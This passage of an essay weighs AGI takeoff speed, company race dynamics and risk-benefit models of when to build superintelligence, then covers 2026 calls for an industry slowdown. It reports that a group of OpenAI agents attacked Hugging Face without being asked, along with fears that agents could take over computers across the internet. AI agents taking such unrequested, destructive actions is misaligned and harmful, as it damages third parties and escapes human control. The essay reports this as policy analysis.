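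Governments can act faster in an emergency. In March 2020 many closed schools and borders within days, but they did so mostly by giving ministers more power and reducing the usual scrutiny. In a fast takeoff, ministers with such powers might have to rely on AI systems for advice about AI and have little time to check that advice.

For disease, poverty and climate change, a slow takeoff would help in the same way as having more and better researchers, and it would face the same bottlenecks. A fast takeoff could bring many discoveries at once, but people would still have to wait for most of the benefits. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander estimates how long AGI would take to spread through society, including the time to get past regulators and learn particular jobs. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten.

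### The wish to be first

The prospect of a fast takeoff adds another reason to build AGI, to do it before someone else does. If AI systems improve by 50% each year, a company three months ahead of its rival has a system about 11% better (1.5^0.25 ≈ 1.11). If they improve tenfold in three months, the leading company's system is ten times better, and the rival may never catch up.

The wish to build AGI can be selfish. In *Motivations and incentives around AGI*, Mironov (2026) imagines a button that creates AGI, with a 20% chance that everyone dies and an 80% chance of great prosperity. An ordinary person who presses it gets a share of the prosperity. A ruler or chief executive might also get lasting power over everyone else, so they have more reason to press it, although their risk of death is the same. If someone is going to press it anyway, each ruler would rather be the one who does.

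A builder may also have a protective purpose, thinking that a careless rival would otherwise build AGI first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He says Anthropic's strategy is to set an example that rivals will copy, not to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

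A company that joins the race to build AGI in order to make it safer can end up increasing the risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if a careless company builds AGI alone, and 10% if a careful company does. If the careful company joins and has an even chance of winning, the average risk falls to 20%. But if the race makes both companies hurry and adds 15 percentage points to each one's risk, the average becomes 35%, and the careful company should have stayed out. It may also be wrong to think it is the careful one, since its rivals probably think the same about themselves.

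In 2023, Peter Barnett, an AI safety researcher, asked companies to say openly if this is why they are building AGI. He wanted them to state that AGI could cause human extinction, that they would rather not have to build it, and that particular circumstances make building it the least bad choice. He also asked them to name the observations that would lead them to stop. Such a statement might put off customers, but Amodei has talked publicly about a high chance of catastrophe without obvious harm to Anthropic's sales.

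Barnett's last demand is the most useful because it would let outsiders check whether the reason still holds. Amodei's essay partly meets it. He names authoritarian states as a reason not to pause, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind.

### Which speed to want and which to prepare for

In 2014 Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that people should try to bring about a slow takeoff but do safety research that would help in a fast one. They preferred a slow takeoff partly because researchers would know what kind of system they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society, as it has with climate change, and might lead to hundreds of times as much safety work. Several developers would also have time to build comparable systems,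 so a single faulty system would be less likely to determine the outcome, though they were not sure that having many developers is better overall.

Their advice to prepare for a fast takeoff follows from the same difference in the amount of work. Suppose 100 times as much safety research gets done in a slow takeoff, and each doubling of research helps equally. One more researcher then makes 100 times as much difference in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. Even if a fast takeoff has a 10% chance, work that helps only in that case is about 11 times as valuable as work that helps only in a slow takeoff (0.1 × 100 against 0.9 × 1).

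The two pieces of advice can conflict. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of AGI modelled on the brain, which might be hard to understand and therefore dangerous in a fast takeoff. For the same reason, it might be bad at redesigning itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Someone who assumes that takeoff will be fast would avoid such a design and could miss this advantage. A reader asked whether the advice changes if making AI safe is very easy or very hard. The reply was that it changes a little, but nobody has good enough evidence about the difficulty to change it much.

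Altman wrote in his February 2023 post on AGI that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and the takeoff to be slow. One reason was that companies might find it easier to coordinate if AGI came early. Another was that early AGI would leave less time for a "compute overhang", a stock of chips that builds up before anyone knows how to make AGI with them. A bigger stock would let more copies of the first AGI start work at once.

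This argument has weakened as AI companies have bought chips faster. OpenAI's own computing capacity grew many times over in the two years to the end of 2025, as investors and customers put more money into the company. If building AGI sooner attracts the money that pays for the chips, it creates much of the overhang it was supposed to avoid.

### When the risk is worth taking

A simple formula brings these considerations together. Building AGI now is worth the risk if

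(1 − p)B − pL > W

Here p is the chance of catastrophe, B is the benefit if things go well, L is the loss if they don't, and W is what people would gain by waiting or by using narrow systems instead. All three values measure a change from life as it is. Rearranging gives the highest risk worth taking:

p < (B − W)/(B + L)

With a B of 100, an L of 300 and a W of 30, people should accept a risk of up to 17.5%.

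The speed of takeoff affects p most directly. If a slow takeoff had five stages, each with a 4% chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 18%. If people learned enough from each stage to halve the risk of every stage, the total would be about 10%. In a fast takeoff they would have no time to learn, so the risk would stay at about 18%. But a slow takeoff has its own dangers, because more people get powerful systems while nobody has a superintelligence to defend against misuse.

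B may be larger in a fast takeoff because cures come sooner, although trials and slow adoption would reduce the difference, and some of the benefits for policy would disappear. W is probably larger too, because people have to do beforehand much of the safety work that they could do along the way in a slow takeoff, which makes waiting more valuable. Raising W from 30 to 60 in the example lowers the acceptable risk to 10%. Building AGI then fails the test in the fast takeoff, where the risk is 18%, but passes in the slow takeoff, where the risk is 10%.

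Nobody knows the real numbers. For p, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% at one extreme and, at the other, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun's view that a nuclear holocaust is much more likely. Musk has said about 20%, Amodei 10–25% and Hinton 10–20%, though Hinton added that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Some of these figures refer to human extinction and others to any catastrophe. Amodei also objects to treating p as a roll of the dice, because it depends on how carefully people build and govern AI. He is right, but the formula can account for this by comparing one way of building AGI with another.

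### A person of 30 and a person of 75

Mironov imagines a choice between AGI that arrives in 3 years with a 20% chance of killing everyone and AGI that arrives in 15 years with a 5% chance. In both cases, if people survive, AGI has a 20% chance of curing all illness, including ageing.

At recent American death rates, nearly everyone aged 30 lives another 3 years, and about 97% live another 15. Among people aged 75, about 90% live another 3 years and about 35% live another 15.

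| | AGI in 3 years | AGI in 15 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person of 30 is alive after AGI arrives | 80% | 92% |
| Person of 30 gets the cure | 16% | 18% |
| Person of 75 is alive after AGI arrives | 72% | 33% |
| Person of 75 gets the cure | 14% | 7% |

The 30-year-old should wait, even if they care only about themselves, because waiting gives them a better chance of the cure and 12 more years before they face the risk.

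The choice is closer for the 75-year-old than the table suggests, because waiting also gives them ordinary years that an early catastrophe might take away. If a cured person lives another Y years, the 75-year-old can expect about 8.8 + 0.145Y further years with early AGI and 11.7 + 0.067Y with late AGI. Early AGI is better only if Y is more than about 38. Mironov is right that a 75-year-old "may well" prefer early AGI, but a cure that added only twenty healthy years would not make it the better choice.

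Suppose the person of 75 also cares about their grandchildren and later generations. If a cured life lasts 100 years, early AGI gives them about 23 expected years, compared with 18 if they wait. But waiting lowers the chance of extinction by 15 percentage points. Waiting is better for them if they value humanity's survival at least as much as about 32 extra years of their own life (4.9/0.15), and most people probably value it far more. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, waiting is better unless the 12-year wait brings at least a 16% chance of extinction from other causes.

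These results depend on Mironov's assumption that waiting reduces the risk by three quarters. If waiting 12 more years reduced it only from 20% to 19%, many more people would prefer early AGI. He also leaves out the chance that doctors using narrow AI systems would find some of the cures during the wait.

### Jones and Bostrom on timing

Economists and philosophers have published more careful versions of this calculation. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. In the first of two models he presented at Markus' Academy (2023), AI raises economic growth but brings a risk of extinction every year, and a planner chooses how long to keep using it.

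For example, AI might make consumption grow by 10% a year but carry a 1% annual risk of extinction. If people value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, less than the 10% they gain. As they get richer, each extra dollar is worth less to them and staying alive is worth more. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

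The stopping point depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If doubling people's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, the planner uses AI for 40 years. People end up about 55 times as rich, and the total risk of extinction is about 33%. If doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter, the planner stops after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. Economists consider both assumptions reasonable, so the model doesn't support firm advice about growth.

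In Jones's second model, AI also reduces deaths from other causes, and the planner accepts much more risk because the benefit and the loss are then both years of life. Rich people gain little from more money, but another ten years of life are still worth a lot to them. The model therefore supports taking risks with AI in the hope of ending disease much more than in the hope of faster growth.

The planner in Jones's model can turn AI off, which assumes a fairly slow takeoff. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in three months, society would face most of the risk at once and might not be able to turn it off.

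Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence with a risky operation for a disease that is otherwise fatal. He counts only the interests of people alive now, who can expect about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy if

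(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any p below 97%. If successful AI extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. When people can also wait for AI to become safer, the best choice depends on how fast the risk falls. In a simplified version of Bostrom's model, people die from other causes at a rate m, and the risk from AI falls at a rate s. Their chance of living to see a successful launch is highest if they launch when the risk has fallen to m/(m + s). The table assumes a starting risk of 50% and an m of 2.5% a year, which matches a life expectancy of 40 years.

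| Yearly fall in the risk from AI (s) | Launch when the risk is | Best delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Already low enough (below 71%) | None |
| 3% | 45% | 3 years |
| 10% | 20% | 9 years |
| 50% | 5% | 5 years |

Delaying the launch is pointless if the risk hardly falls, and the delay can be short if the risk falls quickly. Bostrom finds the same pattern, with delays mostly under ten years. People who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, because centuries of extra life count for less to them. People who are old or ill, or whose lives are poor or painful, have more reason to want an early launch.

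He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and use it in their work. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. But the plan only works if someone can hold AGI at that stage without the system improving itself or a rival overtaking them. A fast takeoff would make the pause most necessary and hardest to carry out. If people doubt they could pause at that point, they have a reason to slow down earlier.

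The biggest limitation of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it leaves out future generations. He says in the introduction that people would have to consider other important factors to decide what is best overall. In the simplified model, someone who cares only about humanity's survival would replace the 2.5% death rate with the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If that chance is 0.1% and the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, they should wait 39 years instead of 9. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile on this view.

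The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. In *Full speed ahead*, he writes that he is 58 and worries about whether AI will kill him before he is 65. A Swedish man his age has only about a 5% chance of dying from ordinary causes by then, so a 10% risk from AI would be the greater danger to him over the next few years. Bostrom could reply that the comparison changes over thirty years, because ordinary causes would probably kill Häggström by then.

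Tom Houlden added safety progress and ordinary economic growth to Jones's model in *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024). In August 2025 he reported that his code had missed the best solutions because of an error, and that in the corrected version pausing is best in some cases where it was not in the original. Another model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, suggests that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people should accept even more. Better safety techniques might then lead selfish builders to launch sooner, so the techniques would not always reduce the total risk.

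### The calls to slow down in 2026

This trade-off became a practical question in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a group of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet.

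He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, with help from their governments, and that those governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when studying the available AI models to learn about dangerous ones was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models are capable enough to teach researchers a lot. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

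Even Bostrom's way of counting may support a two-year delay. About 120 million people, or 1.5% of everyone alive, would die in that time. Even if AGI could have prevented all of those deaths, the delay would be worth it for people alive today if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 1.5 percentage points. Cutting a 10% risk by a sixth would be enough. The delay helps only if the companies that might cause the catastrophe also slow down.

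Altman said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, and Musk endorsed Amodei's call, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back what they developed. Holding models back would protect the public from misuse but would not stop a company from using its own models to build better ones, the process that worries Amodei most.

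Governments were less willing to slow down. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

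In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal, and the leading company has the most to gain if everyone slows down together. This is a good reason for governments to set and enforce the limits, but it doesn't show that the limits would be harmful.

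On 30 November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests, evaluators inside companies, safety thresholds and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days for now, though the period could grow.

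A waiting period sets a minimum length for each round of self-improvement. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 rounds a year, and a 90-day wait about four. Training a new model now takes months, so a 14-day wait makes little difference. In a fast takeoff, where a round might otherwise take a day or two, the rule would slow self-improvement a great deal, but only at companies that followed it.

Anthropic also delayed training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, the company will use the six weeks to improve security, after finding more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October, with access similar to employees'. An AI law may have a better chance of passing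 in the new Congress, where the Democrats will have a majority, but Trump could veto it.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Under the formula, a permanent ban makes sense only if p will stay too high however long people wait, or if people can get enough of the benefits from weaker systems. A ban that lasted until researchers could show that a system was safe would require only that p is too high now.

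Amodei still opposes a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are great, and people can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz finds no explanation for why Amodei believes it can be built safely. Mowshowitz also thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China to take more care. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country and company joined it. Nobody could then beat a careful builder to AGI, so Amodei would have to justify his answer by the benefits and the risk alone.
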